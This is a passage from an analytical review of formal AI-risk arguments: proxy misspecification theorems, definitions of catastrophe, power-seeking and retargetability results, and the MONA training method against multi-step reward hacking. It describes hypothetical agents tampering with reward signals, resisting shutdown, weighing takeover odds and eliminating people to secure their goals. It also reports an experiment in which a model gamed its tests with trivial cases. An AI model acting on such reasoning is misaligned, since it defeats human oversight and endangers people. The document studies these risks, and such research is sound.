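The starting point affects how soon the harm appears. If x starts at 1 and y at 9, the true utility starts at 4. As the agent increases x, the true utility first rises to 4.47, when x is 5. It then falls back to 4 when x is 9, and ends at 3.16. People who judged the agent by its early results would conclude that the proxy worked well.

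The loss in this example is moderate because the square root never falls below 0. If the true utility were log x + log y, it would fall without limit as y approached 0. So omitting an attribute leads to catastrophe only if having almost none of it is ruinous. The attributes must also compete for resources, because if the agent could increase x without reducing y, omitting y from the proxy would do no harm.

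Kovarik replies that designers inside this model could easily write a safe proxy by telling the agent to maximise whichever attribute is smaller. The agent then sets both to 5, which is the best division here. This proxy also works reasonably well if the designers don't know how much each attribute matters. If the true utility were √x + 3√y, an equal division would give a utility of 8.94, while the best division would give 10 and the proxy √x would still give 3.16.

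This solution requires a complete list of attributes, which is part of the model but isn't available to designers in the real world. Kovarik agrees that omitting something people value is a real problem. But he argues that anyone who can read the model's description can easily solve the problem within the model, so the model cannot show that nearly every specification is dangerous.

Cross and colleagues also report an objection by Neth (2026) that the work considers too few kinds of proxy. Designers might write a proxy that, like Kovarik's, depends on every attribute but is simpler than the true utility. However, such a proxy isn't necessarily safe. With the proxy √x + 0.01√y, the agent puts 9.999 into x and 0.001 into y, and the true utility is 3.19, hardly better than if the proxy had left out y. Cross and colleagues analyse a similar model and give a condition under which some proxies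 that depend on every attribute are catastrophic.

### A single wrong value

Cross and colleagues also consider errors in the value of particular states. Their simplest model has finitely many states, and people and the agent each assign every state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. The agent cares about which state it brings about, with no sum over time. As its power grows, the probability that it brings about one of the states it values most approaches 1. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values *catastrophic* if this growth in power drives the expected human value down to its lowest level in the model, whatever the initial probabilities and however the agent optimises.

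If people don't value all states equally and give no state a value of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states. In other words, an error about a single state may be enough. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. An agent that agrees about the first three but gives the collision a value of 1 will cause the collision. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and the guarantee would have to rule out an error about any of them.

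States that people give the maximum value of 1 offer some protection, because a catastrophe requires the agent to be wrong about all of them and about a terrible state. When people use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (k + 1)/n, where k is the number of states with value 1 and n is the total number of states.

These theorems prove only that a catastrophic proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose one of the railway agent's four settings, chosen at random, is replaced with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent causes a collision only if the collision setting is the one replaced and its new value exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%.

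Random errors are much more dangerous in a large world where most states are worthless. Suppose there are a million states, the best has a value of 0.9 and nearly all the others have a value of 0. If 1% of the agent's values are random, at least one of those 10,000 values almost certainly exceeds 0.9. An agent that can reach every state will choose the one with the highest wrong value. Since the errors are random, that state is almost certainly worthless, and the agent does no better than if all its values were random.

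### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) develops this idea into a bound on how much designers must tell an agent about what they want. Its model uses a *consequentialist objective*, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. An outcome can be a whole trajectory of observations, so the objective doesn't have to be a sum of rewards on states.

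The designers fix a proxy reward r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward r of each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues compare an *uninformed policy* with an *uninformed reward function*. Both are chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' preferences, but a capable agent maximises the reward function. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. If an untrained network instead scored the camera images of a superintelligent robot that maximised those scores, the robot might rearrange the world into something people would not recognise.

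The *contemporary value* V₀ is the highest expected true reward of any uninformed policy. The *primordial value* V̄ is the highest expected true reward that an agent can achieve by maximising an uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues focus on environments in which V̄ is close to 0 and V₀ is far above it. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best uninformed reward function.

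Their main theorem has three conditions, besides the technical assumptions that V̄ is not negative and that an optimal policy exists:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The true reward function is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent's policies can produce.
- Maximising the proxy achieves an expected true reward of at least V†.

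The theorem concludes that

$$I(r;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\bigl(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\bigr).$$

I(r; r̂) is the *mutual information* between the true reward function and the proxy, measured in bits. If the designers send the agent a message of fixed length from which it constructs r̂, the message must contain at least this many bits. To find p, take each outcome in turn and ask how likely a capable agent is to succeed if it tries to bring that outcome about, averaged over the possible environments. The highest of these probabilities is p. The function D measures how different two probabilities are:

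$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

A special case in the paper shows why p matters. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which, so to succeed half the time they need a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in about half the groups. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ at 0.001, the bound is about 4 bits per group, or 4,000 bits in total.

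That is only 500 bytes, so the theorem implies a practical obstacle only if p or V̄ + σ̄/2 is extremely small. Marklund and colleagues argue that such small values are realistic for a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of records because any given one is unlikely to be attainable.

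These are rough guesses. The bound depends on how rare safe records are, not on their length. If one record in 1,000 were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to pick out a safe one, even if it were terabytes long. Safe records may be far rarer than that if nearly all possible records are gibberish, but the theorem doesn't establish how rare they are.

The first condition is the least realistic, because if rewards are independent, learning that one outcome is good tells us nothing about any other outcome, however similar. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same true reward, and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The bound is the same, except that p is now the highest probability of reaching any one cluster.

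Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because in a deterministic environment a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome if all its outcomes are reachable in exactly the same environments. But a large cluster should usually be easier to reach, since the agent needs to reach only one of its outcomes. If the agent could reach some cluster in half of the possible environments, the bound in the example would fall to about 8 bits. They describe their clusters as an extreme case and leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

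The theorem also assumes much of what A2 and A3 are supposed to establish. If maximising an arbitrary reward function did little harm, V̄ would be close to V₀ and the bound would be small. The example of the humanoid robot makes a large gap plausible but doesn't prove that one exists. The theorem shows that, where such a gap exists, a proxy that contains too little information about the true reward falls below the threshold on average.

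### Limited capability

An uninformed policy is harmless in this model because the agent doesn't know enough to do damage. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted. If it were highly capable and its proxy rewarded few outages and good results in a simulator, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. This would reduce reported outages but make a large blackout more likely.

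In a third theorem, *Goldilocks' law*, Marklund and colleagues show that an agent of limited capability can benefit from a poor proxy. Here the sets of policies and outcomes are finite. The agent starts from the uninformed policies with the highest expected true reward, each equally likely, and a parameter λ controls how far it moves towards policies with a higher proxy reward. It chooses policy π with a probability proportional to e^{λf̂(π)}, where f̂(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward. If there is a positive probability that some of the starting policies are truly better than others, then however few bits the designers may convey, there is a proxy and a positive λ with which the agent does better than V₀.

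For example, suppose there are a million starting policies. Half of them have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. All but one of the rest have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The last policy exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it has a proxy reward of 10 but a true reward of 0.

| λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.005 |

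At first, the proxy helps the agent favour the better half of the policies. But the exploiting policy's weight grows much faster, from about 1% of the total at λ = 1 to over 99% at λ = 2. The theorem guarantees an improvement for some λ, but that improvement may be small. Designers also can't use the theorem to find that λ or to predict how suddenly performance will drop beyond it.

All three theorems concern a proxy that the designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep learning what people want while it acts, but leave open whether this would prevent a catastrophe.

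### A scale for catastrophe

The primordial value is an awkward reference point because we have to know what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do before we can define a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues say they used such a definition in an early version of the paper on consequentialist objectives and now consider it problematic. The new definition uses the two reference points introduced earlier, the return without the agent (the *baseline value*) and the orthogonal value.

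This definition uses the reward-function model directly, with a true reward function r: S → ℝ and a discount factor. The trajectory behind the orthogonal value must be independent of r. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories, it has the one that the shortest computer program can describe. If V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value, performance V is η-*catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, when

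$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

If η is 0, any performance at or below the baseline counts, but if η is 1, performance counts only if it is at least as bad as the unrelated trajectory.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid whose opposite edges connect. One random cell is desirable and another is undesirable, and the reward depends on the distance to each. The world starts near the desirable cell and tends to move closer to it if nobody deploys the agent. This starting position and drift represent past and future human effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

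They use the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build structures from blocks, to argue that such a drop counts as a catastrophe. A player has spent a long time building a city and is considering deploying an AI to help. The game world has a billion positions, each of which can hold one of 440 types of block. A Python program needs only 12 symbols, apart from code that all such programs share, to describe a process that picks a random arrangement of blocks at every step. A random arrangement almost certainly contains no city. Another short program fills the world with air. A program that produced a good city would have to describe its buildings and parks, which presumably takes more than 12 symbols. An agent that brings the return down to the orthogonal value has in effect undone all the player's work.

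The worst possible outcome is different. If the player had a phobia of spiders, it might be a city in which every building looked like a giant spider. That would also take a long program to describe, so a trajectory unrelated to the player's wishes would almost never contain it. Cross and colleagues count an outcome as fully catastrophic only if it is the worst in the model, which here would be the spider city. The orthogonal value fits the risk argument better, because in that argument the AI destroys what people value as a side effect, without wishing to harm them.

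The argument about *Minecraft* is informal, and the definition depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the best city has the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological. The definition provides a scale for measuring an agent's performance but makes no prediction about AI, so one still has to show that a given agent would score badly.

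### Whether simple models can establish the law

Kovarik doubts that anyone can prove the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's law* in a model simple enough to analyse. To apply the law to a model, he first matches each abstract state with a real-world situation. A state counts as extinction if everyone is dead in the matching situation. A goal leads to extinction if every state above some point in its ranking is an extinction state. The law holds in the model if, in some suitable sense, a large share of goals lead to extinction.

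He conjectures that the law fails in every model that is both easy to write down and informative about reality. Many models, such as the game of chess, have no state that stands for extinction. If a model does have one, its author must have specified which states count as extinction, so a large penalty for extinction is easy to define in the model, though it is hard to define in the real world.

Kovarik gives a counterexample himself, but considers it silly. Suppose the outcomes are infinite sequences of digits, where one randomly chosen sequence stands for utopia and all the others stand for extinction. Specifying the safe sequence would take infinite work, so the law holds, but the example doesn't show whether real values are hard to specify. The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues has a similar weakness. When the rewards of different outcomes are independent, they follow no pattern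 that a short description could capture, whereas human values do have patterns, even though they are complicated.

The conjecture is hard to test because Kovarik doesn't define when a model is accurate enough to count, so a defender can reject a counterexample as unrealistic. If the conjecture is true, the lack of a rigorous proof is only weak evidence that AI is safe, since we wouldn't expect such a proof even if the danger were real. A proof of catastrophe in a simple model would also be only weak evidence of danger, unless we have independent reasons to believe the model's assumptions.

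Kovarik thinks it may be possible to split the question of AI risk into parts and study each in its own model. The theorems on power and resources concern A2, while those on omitted attributes, wrong values and limited information mainly concern A1. None of them tests A4, the premise that a powerful agent will get around restrictions. In these models, the modeller lists every action the agent can take, so the agent cannot regain an action that a restriction removes from the list.

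## Other definitions of a goal that lead to the same conclusion

Kovarik gave no argument for his claim that most reasonable definitions of a goal would serve the risk argument as well as a reward function does. We can check the claim one definition at a time, with a test that collects what premises A1 and A2 require of a goal. The test is our own analysis and not a published result. A definition keeps the conclusion if the goals people would write in it meet four conditions:

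- *Scope*: the goal ranks outcomes in the world at large, so resources can affect how well the agent does.
- *Gain*: the agent can always do better, or at least make success more likely.
- *Reach*: the goal covers enough of the future for resources to pay off.
- *Omission*: the goal leaves out part of what people value.

Each condition can fail separately. Scope fails for a program whose score depends only on the moves of an abstract chess game. Gain fails for a constant reward function. Reach fails for an agent that needs 20 steps to build a machine but counts reward only over the next ten. Omission fails for an agent with the true reward function, because that agent might gather resources but would spare people. If a goal meets all four conditions, the agent has a reason to take resources and no adequate reason to stop before it harms anyone. Whether people then die depends on premises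 A3 and A4, which are mostly about the world and the agent's power.

The reward-function model allows goals that meet all four conditions but doesn't guarantee any of them, so other definitions shouldn't have to guarantee them either. It is fairer to test whether a dangerous goal remains dangerous when rewritten under another definition. Take the AI that wants as many tiny pictures of smiling humans as possible. In the base model, r(s) is the number of such pictures in state s.

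### Scoring only the final outcome

Suppose the AI cares only about how many pictures exist at the last step, T. To express this in the base model, we set the reward to 0 at every earlier step and to u(s_T), the utility of the final state, at step T. This preserves the ranking of plans, but the state must now include the time step, because the same world gets a reward of 0 at step T − 1 and its full utility at step T.

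A goal that depends only on the final state can make an agent more willing to invest in resources than summed rewards would. In the earlier example, the agent could earn 1 per step or first spend 20 steps building a machine that earns 3 per step. Suppose the output is now pictures, which last. If only the final number of pictures counts, building the machine is still better once T exceeds 30. In the base model, a picture earns 1 for every step in which it exists, so early pictures count for more. Working at once then returns T(T + 1)/2 and building returns 3(T − 20)(T − 19)/2, so building is better only from T = 47. For horizons from 31 to 46, only the agent with the final-state goal builds the machine.

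How far an AI's plans reach depends on the date its goal refers to. An AI that cares only about the number of pictures tonight would gain little from a plan to mine the Moon, and it would not care what happens after midnight.

### Rewards for actions and for whole histories

Many textbooks let the reward depend on the agent's action as well as on the state. If the reward depends on the action and the state it leads to, we can turn it into a reward over states alone by recording the last action in the state. If it depends on the state in which the agent acted, we must record that previous state too. The only drawback is a larger model. For the robot with nine cells and five actions, recording the last action makes 45 states, and recording the previous cell as well makes at most 405.

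Suppose the AI is rewarded for an act and gets a reward of 1 each time it makes a picture, whatever happens to the picture afterwards. It has no reason to protect finished pictures, but it still needs paper, electricity and freedom from interruption to keep making new ones over a million steps. The goal therefore still has scope, and the AI still has an incentive to protect itself.

A utility function on trajectories is a broader definition of a goal. It can be translated into a reward function over states by treating the whole history as the state and making the reward at each step the change in utility. This definition allows any utility function, including the one that the spinning robot maximises, and that robot gains nothing from resources. The conclusion therefore holds only for some utility functions on trajectories.

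The goal Ngo describes, writing a book that somebody reads in every year of the next thousand, leads to the same conclusion. An AI with this goal could always make success a little more likely, for example by hiding copies underground or preventing wars. To achieve the goal, it needs only one living reader a year and no other people.

Histories can also matter for recognising harm. Kovarik imagines a superintelligence that can only make legal moves in a game of Go. It might influence the world by spelling out messages to its human opponent over many moves. No single board position contains the conversation, so a modeller who judges each position separately would miss the danger.

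### Rankings without numbers

Kovarik's criterion for a goal that leads to extinction, mentioned earlier, needs only a ranking. Let g be a goal that ranks a set Ω of outcomes, any two of which are comparable, and call an outcome *extinction-level* if it stands for a world in which everyone is dead. The goal incentivises extinction if every outcome from some ω₀ upwards is extinction-level:

$$\exists\,\omega_0\in\Omega\;\;\forall\,\omega\in\Omega:\quad \omega\ge_g\omega_0\;\Rightarrow\;\omega\text{ is extinction-level.}$$

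If there are finitely many outcomes, a goal incentivises extinction exactly when everyone is dead in every top-ranked outcome. The top-ranked outcomes rank at least as high as any ω₀, so the definition requires them all to be extinction-level. Conversely, if they are all extinction-level, any of them can serve as ω₀. If a goal ranks 1,000 outcomes and only the best is lethal, it meets the definition, but an agent that could reach only the second best would harm nobody. A goal that ranks all outcomes equally doesn't meet it if any of them is safe, because they are all top-ranked.

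We can translate a finite ranking into the base model by numbering the ranks from the bottom and using the numbers as utilities of the final outcome. But the ranking doesn't fix the gaps between these numbers, so it doesn't determine which gambles the agent should take. Suppose the picture-maker ranks being shut down lowest, running an ordinary factory next, and covering the Earth in pictures highest. The utilities 0, 1 and 2 fit this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1,000. If a failed takeover attempt leads to shutdown, an agent with the first set of utilities will try only when its chance of success exceeds one half. With the second set, it will try when the chance exceeds one in a thousand. Kovarik's definition therefore suits an agent powerful enough to choose its outcome almost with certainty, but it leaves open when a weaker agent would take the risk.

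Kovarik expects most of his ideas to extend to rankings that don't compare every pair of outcomes. His example is a goal that sorts outcomes into "good", "meh", "I don't know" and "bad", without ranking "meh" against "I don't know". His definition still works because the good outcomes outrank all the others.

This definition can mislead when a goal doesn't rank the best outcomes against each other. Suppose x and y both outrank everything else, neither outranks the other, and only x is lethal. If we choose x as ω₀, no other outcome ranks as high, so the goal counts as incentivising extinction even though the agent could just as well bring about y. For finite sets of outcomes, we can fix the definition by requiring every outcome that no other outranks to be lethal.

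### A target to reach

Some versions of the risk argument don't use a reward function. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about AI systems that use their knowledge of the world to plan how to achieve their objectives, and then carry out the plans. An objective can be a target that the agent either reaches or misses, such as "make a million pictures". This sounds safer than "make as many as possible", because pictures after the millionth are worth nothing.

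In the base model, the reward is 1 at the last step if there are a million pictures and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of success. The agent can never be certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it is 90% confident in its count, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, raising its confidence to 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Because the agent values nothing else, even a tiny increase in confidence is a reason to recount. The robot that valued only the first coffee had nothing left to do after delivery, but that example assumed it knew it had delivered the coffee.

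The same reasoning applies to survival. Taylor (2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources to succeed at its task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which an AI ends its dependence on people and then eliminates them to be more certain that they cannot switch it off.

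However, a target makes the agent far more cautious. Suppose its chance of success is 0.999, a successful takeover would raise this to 0.9999, and a failed one would mean missing the target. The attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds with a probability above 0.999/0.9999, or about 99.91%. By contrast, an agent that wants as many pictures as possible, could make a million times as many after a takeover, and would make none if it failed would try at any chance of success above one in a million. So the conclusion still holds for targets if we assume unlimited power, as the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's law* does. For agents with limited power, the choice between a target and an open-ended goal could matter a great deal.

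This caution disappears when a failed attempt can't undo what the robot has already achieved. If the robot has probably delivered its coffee, trying and failing to seize better sensors won't undo the delivery, so even a small chance of learning more and correcting a mistake makes the attempt worthwhile.

Sometimes an AI can reach its target directly by killing people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that is told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases and decides that the best way is to eliminate all life. The problem is that the goal omits any requirement to preserve life, and it would remain even if the AI were perfectly certain of its results.

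### A reward signal that the agent receives

In much of reinforcement learning, the reward is a number the agent receives as an input. We can express this as a reward function over states by including that number in the state and letting r(s) equal it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats rewards that an agent perceives as a special case of rewards on hidden states, because one can always encode the reward in the observation. But r(s) then depends directly on the input rather than on what the designers had in mind. For example, if a counter tallies the pictures and sends the total to the AI, the reward depends on the pictures only while the counter works.

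Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne studied agents of this kind in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Their agent has to learn what produces its reward. Everything the picture-maker has seen fits two hypotheses, that reward comes from pictures and that reward comes from whatever signal arrives. To find out which is true, it has to create a situation where the two predict different rewards, for example by tampering with the counter.

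A small calculation shows when the experiment is worthwhile. Suppose ordinary work earns 10 per step, and tampering takes 20 steps in which the AI earns nothing. If the signal is what counts, the AI then earns 1,000 per step. If the pictures are what count, it goes back to earning 10. Suppose it gives the signal hypothesis a probability of only 1%. Over T steps, the experiment has an expected return of

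$$(T-20)\,(0.99\times 10+0.01\times 1000)=19.9\,(T-20),$$

while ordinary work returns 10T. The experiment is better from T = 41. If the probability is one in 10,000, it is better from T = 2,041. A strong initial belief that the pictures matter raises the horizon at which tampering pays, but no belief short of certainty rules it out for an agent that looks far enough ahead.

Cohen and his co-authors consider an agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an environment it doesn't fully know. They make six assumptions:

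1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal is what counts.
4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
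6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions explain why the agent would experiment, and the last two explain why it would succeed. Cohen acknowledges exceptions. An agent that has only seen chessboards may be strongly biased against the signal hypothesis, because a world containing only a chessboard is simpler to describe than an Earth with a computer simulating one. A short planning horizon undermines the fourth assumption, because the experiment then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

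The danger to people comes from what the AI would do to keep control of the signal. Once it receives the highest possible number at every step, it can still make it more likely that the number stays high, and people who want to repair the counter threaten that. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an expected competition for resources such as energy, in which the AI leaves people none for growing food. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

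This part of the argument has the same structure and the same weak point as the argument about targets. An AI that already expects nearly the highest reward gains very little from further security and would lose almost everything in a failed takeover. The argument therefore works only if the AI is almost certain of winning, which is a stronger claim than the sixth assumption.

The odds of winning a fight matter less when the agent can also change the scale of its rewards. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that reads its reward function from an input terminal. The current function counts new paperclips, and ordinary work makes ten per step. The agent could instead enter a new function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step. It will fight people who stand in the way even if it has only a 1% chance of winning.

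Designers can remove this incentive. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend that an agent judge future states by the reward function it has now, a principle they call *current-RF optimization*. Entering a new function makes no paperclips, so it earns nothing under the current one. This returns us to the base model, in which r is fixed. The agent still has a use for all the metal on Earth, and it may now have a reason to stop people from changing its reward function, since a successor with another function would make fewer paperclips.

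### Obeying a rule as often as possible

Kovarik doubts that giving an AI rules or virtues instead of an outcome to bring about is enough to avoid this conclusion, because an AI can also optimise how well it follows the rules. He points out that acting virtuously is probably much easier when all humans, and all other beings the AI could wrong, are dead.

In the base model, the reward at each step is minus the number of violations in that step. The state has to include enough of the past, such as the promises the AI has made, to determine whether something is a violation. Suppose an AI must give a correct and prompt answer to everyone who asks it something, and that even at its best it fails each of 8 billion people once a year. If killing a person counts as one violation, killing everyone at the start adds 8 billion violations and prevents all later ones. Over any horizon longer than a year,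 this results in fewer violations than serving people as well as it can. If killing counts a thousand times as much, the horizon has to be longer than a thousand years.

The example depends on the AI having duties. If its rules were all prohibitions, it could keep a perfect record by harmlessly switching itself off. But if it has a duty to answer questions, an idle AI breaks that rule whenever somebody asks one, so it can reach zero violations only when nobody is left to ask. Rewarding good conduct instead of penalising bad conduct changes the danger. An AI that gets a reward of 1 for every act of kindness needs people to be kind to, so it would not kill them all, but it might keep them in need of help.

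Kovarik adds that it is enough for training to strongly favour policies with fewer violations, even if nobody writes the count down. Training can also count only the violations that somebody detects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to a corporation that should maximise profit within the law but instead looks for loopholes, or breaks the law in ways that nobody can detect.

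The translation loses the ordinary sense of a rule. Most people who think killing is wrong don't mean that one should kill once to prevent two later killings. The reasoning about totals doesn't apply to a rule that restricts each action, regardless of what that action would prevent later.

### Agents that choose well without maximising

The agents discussed so far all choose the option that is best by their own standard. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, keep the reward or utility function but also consider agents that choose in other ways. They generalise the 2021 theorem that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

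The video game *Pac-Man* illustrates the idea. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have the utilities 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. An agent that maximises utility goes right in four of them. An agent that minimises utility also goes right in four, because death has the lowest utility in only two. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility. Its probability of survival is at least 0.993 in four arrangements and about 0.007 in the other two.

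A *satisficer* picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough, which here means worth at least 3. In the two arrangements where death is worth 0, the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death is good enough, so it has an even chance of dying. No arrangement makes it more likely to die than to survive.

The common property is *retargetability*. A way of choosing takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and yields a probability for each set of outcomes. It is retargetable from a set A to a set B if some rearrangement of θ turns every parameter favouring A into one favouring B. A single rearrangement never turns two different parameters into the same one, so at least as many rearranged versions of any θ favour B as favour A. If there are n such rearrangements and their results never coincide, at least n times as many favour B. In *Pac-Man*, n is 2, because death can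 swap utilities with either the cherry or the apple.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this covers every way of choosing that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that B contains n copies of A in a precise sense. Their examples include taking the best of k randomly drawn options and *quantilizing*, which means picking at random from a top fraction of the options. An agent that always goes left, whatever its parameter is, is not retargetable.

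A learning algorithm must also be competent to be retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the older algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can direct it to anything beyond. A better algorithm might also explore the next three rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If both items have positive and different rewards, the trained agent stays in the first room only when the key has the higher reward, and swapping the rewards then makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they become more capable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

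The result depends on whether the rewards apply to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions and dies unless he climbs down. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to die as to climb down. If it chooses by the final outcome, most arrangements lead it to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions seems less worrying, and less useful in practice.

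The theorem supports less than its title suggests. Averaged over the six arrangements in *Pac-Man*, each of these agents survives with probability 2/3, but so does an agent that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The figure reflects how many outcomes there are in which the agent survives or dies, and doesn't measure how hard an agent would work to survive. Thorstad's objection to the 2021 theorem also applies here, because designers don't pick an arrangement at random. If a tenth of the outcomes that a satisficer finds good enough are lethal, it brings about a lethal one a tenth of the time, but the theorem doesn't establish what that share would be in the real world.

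### The definitions side by side

The entries below apply to goals like those in the examples. The definitions differ least on omission, because premise A1 is about how hard it is to describe what people value in any form.

| Definition | Translation into the base model | Scope | Gain | Reach | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the final outcome | Reward 0 until step T, with a clock in the state | Yes | Yes | If T is late | Yes |
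| Rewards on states and actions | Last action recorded in the state | If acting takes resources | Yes | If the horizon is long | Yes |
| Utility of trajectories | Whole history as the state | For some functions | For some functions | For some functions | For some functions |
| Ranking without numbers | Rank numbers as final utilities | Yes | Yes, but attitude to risk undefined | If outcomes lie far ahead | Yes |
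| Target to reach | Reward 1 at the end if reached | Yes | Only in probability | If the deadline is late | Yes |
| Received reward signal | Signal included in the state | Yes | Only in probability, once the signal is at its maximum | If the agent plans long-term | Yes |
| Rule compliance counted over time | Minus the number of violations per step | If the rules include duties | While violations remain possible | If the horizon is long | Yes |
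| Choosing without maximising | Same rewards, different way of choosing | If rewards apply to outcomes | Only as a tendency across reward functions | If the outcomes lie far ahead | Yes |

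## Definitions of a goal that weaken or block the conclusion

Some definitions of a goal remove scope, gain or reach. Others leave the goal unchanged but limit how far the agent pursues it, or remove the agent's reason to resist being switched off. All make an AI less useful in some way, and most face the objection that the danger returns in another form. They help only if training can produce such agents and competition doesn't push developers towards less restricted ones.

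### Goals with nothing to gain

A reward function that gives every state the same number creates no incentive to disrupt the environment, so premise A2 fails. But it also gives the agent no reason to do anything useful, and the agent may still behave badly, because its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties between equally rewarded actions.

Whether a goal of being switched off is safer depends on its exact form. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 for every step it is off, over 1,000 steps. It needs one step to switch itself off, and its owners restart it ten steps later. If it keeps switching itself off, it earns 909. If it first spends 50 steps wrecking its power supply so that nobody can restart it, it earns 950. An AI rewarded only for pressing its off switch at the first step has no reason to wreck its power supply.

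Designers could easily train an AI to switch itself off, but nobody would pay for it.

### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

An agent with a short horizon has no reason to pursue rewards beyond that horizon, as in the building example. But most useful work also requires early steps whose benefits come later, so an agent that ignores the future can't plan it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that keeps the short horizon and gets its foresight from an overseer. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

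$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a).$$

Here r^I is the reward for the current step, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the expected sum of later rewards instead of r^A. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If the overseer can't see how a plan would help, the plan's first step earns no approval, so the agent has no reason to learn it.

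The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of undesired actions that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, however little they covered, and for the share of them that its program passed.

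After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a real sorting program. This model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

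In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality and went by cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

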